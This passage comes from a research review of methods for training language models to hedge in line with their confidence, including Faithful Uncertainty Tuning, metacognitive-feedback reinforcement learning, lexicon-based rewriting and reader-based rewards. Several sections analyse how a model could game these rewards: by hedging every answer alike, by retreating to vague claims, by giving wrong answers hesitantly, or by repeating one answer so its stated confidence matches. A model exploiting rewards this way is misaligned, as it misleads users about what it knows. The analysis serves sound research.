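| Untrained | 0.52 / 0.53 / 0.53 | 24% / 45% / 66% |
| Untrained, told to hedge | 0.58 / 0.60 / 0.59 | 25% / 48% / 69% |
| Trained, hedge woven in | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.77 | 22% / 41% / 66% |
| Trained, hedge appended | 0.73 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 23% / 41% / 65% |

Training improved faithfulness far more than prompting did, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points compared with the untrained model under the same prompt. But a model that attached a 50% hedge to every claim would score about 0.75, so a score of 0.78 does not show that the model hedges selectively. The training data are better evidence that it does, because each example pairs an answer with the hedge for that answer, and a model that always used the same hedge would reproduce few of these pairs. On PopQA, the trained model used all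 nine hedges, but it was less faithful than the untrained model on 94 of the 932 test questions. Faithfulness fell most on questions where the model was highly confident and now hedged too much.

Giving vaguer answers would also raise the model's score, since none of the other replies would contradict "someone in the film industry directed it". The training data discourage this, because adding the hedge doesn't remove the name. When Eikema and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question before and after training and grouped them by meaning, they found that the mix of answers hardly changed.

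But some of the hedges are misleading. The method labels an answer "impossible" if no more than one in ten of the other replies agrees with it. The version with woven hedges used "impossible" in 34% of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" in another 20%. If a model names a different director each time, its inconsistent answers suggest uncertainty, but "it is impossible that she directed it" is a confident denial. The accuracy figures miss this problem because they count an answer as right if it contains the correct name anywhere, even in a denial. A developer could replace the phrase with "I'm only guessing, but...". Eikema and colleagues found that a different list of hedges worked just as well, with a score of 0.80.

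### Rewarding a model for judging its own confidence

Liu and colleagues train a model to state faithful numbers and turn them into words afterwards. The model writes a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence. During training it answers each question 32 times, and the agreement among these replies gives its internal confidence in each sentence. The main reward for a reply is

faithfulness reward = average over sentences of 1 − (stated confidence − internal confidence)²

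This reward has a weight of 12. Correctness and calibration against the truth each earn a separate reward with a weight of 1, and following the required format earns further rewards.

The method is called reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, after metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. The feedback comes from showing the model its own reply and asking how well the stated numbers match its internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program compares this estimate with the actual match, which is the share of sentences whose number was within 0.10 of the internal confidence:

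*Z* = 1 − (estimated match − actual match)²

If a reply is more faithful than the average of its group, the program multiplies its lead over that average by 1 + *Z*. Suppose three of the four numbers in a reply are close enough, making the actual match 0.75. An estimate of 0.65 makes *Z* 0.99 and almost doubles the lead, while an estimate of 0.05 makes *Z* 0.51 and multiplies the lead by about 1.5. Replies with below-average faithfulness get no bonus, so the model gains nothing by correctly predicting that it has done badly.

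Liu and colleagues train the model to report its confidence as a number but not to choose hedges, for two reasons. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrases, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalize repetition. A developer may also want different hedges for different readers without repeating the expensive training. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, therefore rewrites the answer, using a choice of hedges for each number and a description of the desired style.

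The table gives average faithfulness on ten question sets, using a version of the score that covers only the range of confidence a model shows.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Metacognitive feedback, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Metacognitive feedback, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

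Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 0.61, even when prompted to attend to their own uncertainty. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for each of naturalness, variety, helpfulness and fit to the context.

The paper reports that the feedback improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by as much as 63% for Qwen, but by 9% for Llama. Ordinary reinforcement learning often left the models writing gibberish, so some of the benefit may come from preventing that rather than from better self-knowledge.

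A model that hedges every answer equally loses reward here. If its internal confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it always states 50%, the average squared gap between its stated and internal confidence is 1/12. With a weight of 12, the penalty averages one point per reply, as much as the accuracy reward gives for a right answer.

The protection against empty answers is weaker. A model gets the full faithfulness reward if it states, with 100% confidence, a claim so vague that no other reply contradicts it. Only the two smaller rewards push the model towards a specific, correct answer. In a trial without the accuracy reward, Llama got 27% of PopQA questions right instead of 39%.

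The choice of training questions made an even bigger difference. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used 2,000 questions on which the model had rated the match between its wording and its confidence very high or very low. When they chose the questions at random, Qwen's faithfulness still rose from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%, which a developer tracking only faithfulness would have missed.

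### Rewriting answers from a lexicon

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite finished answers instead of training the answering model. They choose hedges using a lexicon that lists how confident each one sounds. To build it, they collected hedges from three leading models, inserted each into statements that nobody could verify, and had three small models rate how confident the results sounded. Each entry records the average and spread of the ratings, since readers disagree about what a hedge means.

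To rewrite an answer, the system first estimates the confidence in it. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best of the three signals the researchers tried. The system then adjusts this estimate to match past accuracy, using a correction learned from questions with known answers. It looks up the five hedges in the lexicon whose average and spread come closest to the corrected estimate, and a language model works suitable ones into the answer. When the researchers gave that model the target confidence without the lexicon, its wording matched the target less closely.

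With the agreement signal, the calibration error of the wording fell by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions. It fell by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different set. Yeh and colleagues also report a "faithfulness" measure, but it compares the wording with the truth, not with internal confidence. The three small models that rated the hedges for the lexicon also judged the rewritten answers, so the improvement may be smaller for human readers, though Yeh and colleagues checked these models against human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected.

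Calibration error can fall even if a model hedges every answer the same way. If the agreement signal carried no information, the correction would lead to much the same hedge on every answer, so the hedges can only separate right answers from wrong ones as well as that signal does. To guard against vagueness, Yeh and colleagues used another model to check that the rewritten answer still implied the original one.

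### Scoring an answer by what a reader concludes

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, train a model to write paragraphs that help a reader make good forecasts. They turn a trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the topic, and give the model only the request. A second model plays the reader and uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to the original question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the right answer, a proper scoring rule.

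This reward favours hedges that differ between claims. Suppose every paragraph leaves the reader with two candidates. For half of the questions, the model is 90% sure of one candidate, and for the other half it is 50% sure of each. If its wording conveys this, the average reward is −0.51. If it writes "about 70%" for its preferred candidate every time, it is still calibrated, but the average reward is −0.61. A vague paragraph that says only "a British band" scores much worse, because it gives the reader no name and the right answer gets a probability close to zero.

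After this training, Llama 2 7B wrote paragraphs that helped readers make better-calibrated forecasts than paragraphs by a version trained only to be accurate, with similar or better accuracy. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for science and biomedical questions.

The reward covers only the question the reader has to answer, so the rest of the paragraph can become vaguer without penalty. In biographies, which the training did not include, one version of the calibrated model made more accurate claims than the accuracy-trained model. Band and colleagues attribute this to a higher share of less precise claims. In an example about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model is "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" (he was born in South Africa) but certain that he had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars.

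Stengel-Eskin and colleagues use a simpler reader, who either accepts an answer or rejects it. They hid the answer itself from a listener model, so that it had to judge by tone, detail and hedging. They then trained models on pairs of replies, using this ranking:

- The best outcomes are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong answer that the listener rejects, which count equally.
- A right answer that the listener rejects comes next.
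- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is worst.

In a test on 100 trivia questions, people accepted 47% fewer of the models' wrong answers after the training, and about as many of their right ones. The trained models hedged more when unsure, and sounded more authoritative and gave more detail when right. A model that hedged everything would lose reward on its right answers, because the listener would reject them.

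A model could still exploit the ranking in principle by giving wrong answers hesitantly, because a wrong answer that nobody believes counts as much as a right answer that people trust. The Brier score alone has the same flaw. The training used a fixed set of replies from an untrained model, so the models had little opportunity to learn this strategy. A developer who used the same ranking as a live reward would need to add a bonus for correct answers.

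Rewarding some claims more than others can also distort hedges. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) has a small model choose how confidently to present remembered facts to a second model, which answers the question. A true and useful fact earns up to 2 points, a true but peripheral one earns up to 0.25, and a false one loses up to 1. The small model therefore scores best by presenting a useful fact with a 50% chance of being true as 67% likely, and a peripheral one with the same chance as 20% likely. This may help the second model, but it would mislead a person who read the hedges as probabilities.

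Testing readers can also show whether a text contains any information. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) scores news articles by how much better simulated readers answer questions after reading them. The readers answer from a short note of what they remember, so they can't copy from the article. An article that made no definite claims would score close to zero, although the measure was not designed for hedging. A developer could combine this measure with a reward for calibrated forecasts.

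### Stale labels and surface cues

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning measures the agreement among the model's answers once, before training. If the developer later trains the model on a history of bridges, the model may start answering 1857 every time but still write "possibly", because it learned that hedge when its answers varied. Other changes, such as reinforcement learning, can make a model repeat one answer more often without teaching it anything. Keeping "possibly" would then be more useful to the user than updating the hedge, although the word would no longer match the model's internal confidence.

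Liu and colleagues avoid stale labels during training by measuring confidence from the model's current replies. But this lets the model bring its stated and measured confidence closer together by changing its answers instead of the confidence it states. If it gave the same answer 32 times with 100% confidence, it would earn a perfect faithfulness reward even if the answer was wrong. The accuracy and calibration rewards discourage this, but they have far less weight. The model's habits can also become outdated after training. A system that rewrites each answer can measure agreement afresh every time, but this takes 20 samples, and its correction for past accuracy still becomes outdated.

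A model may also learn a rule based on the form of the question, such as always hedging on rare names. PopQA may make such a rule easy to learn, because about 84% of its test questions ask for a person's name, often that of the director or author of an obscure work.

The test with an invented opening date for a bridge would expose both problems, but it would not show whether an unchanged hedge was stale or came from the form of the question. To find out, a researcher could repeat the hedge training with fresh labels, which should remove a stale hedge. A hedge that depends on the form of the question would probably persist in answers about other bridges.

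### From quiz questions to advice

Liu and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether this training carries over to new tasks. Their reinforcement learning used only PopQA, and the models scored at least 0.80 on all ten test tasks, which included mathematics problems and science exams. But a warm-up stage had already trained the models on 200 replies from each task, with the measured confidence attached, so the tasks were not entirely new to them. Without the warm-up, Llama still averaged about 0.81, but Qwen averaged only 0.69, less than it could have scored by hedging at 50% on every answer.

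None of the ten sets asks for advice, and most replies were limited to 256 tokens, or about 200 words. The biographies by Band and colleagues are better evidence about long answers, although they come from a small model released in 2023. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained models to divide a long answer into claims and state a confidence for each. They first trained the confidence to match the truth, then trained the answers to be more factual. Claims in biographies were up to 39.9% more accurate than with competing methods. The answers kept their factual recall, so the models had not become more accurate simply by leaving facts out.

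Advice is harder to score because much of it has no answer key, though later events can supply one for predictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on about 50,000 open-ended forecasting questions. Of the three rewards it compared, correctness plus a Brier term gave the best accuracy and calibration. It used the Brier score alone for yes-or-no questions. That is safe when the model only states the probability of an event, because the model can't choose an answer that is certain to be wrong.

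Faithful Uncertainty Tuning relies only on agreement between the model's replies, so it could be applied even to the homeowner's question about whether oak doors are worth a longer wait, which no later event can settle. If the model favoured oak in all ten replies, the method would teach it to write, "It is certain that the oak doors are worth the wait." But the agreement would show only that the model consistently favours oak, and the homeowner might care much more about having a kitchen sooner. A developer should therefore apply the method only to the factual claims in such advice, like how long the doors take to arrive, and train the model to present its preference as a preference.
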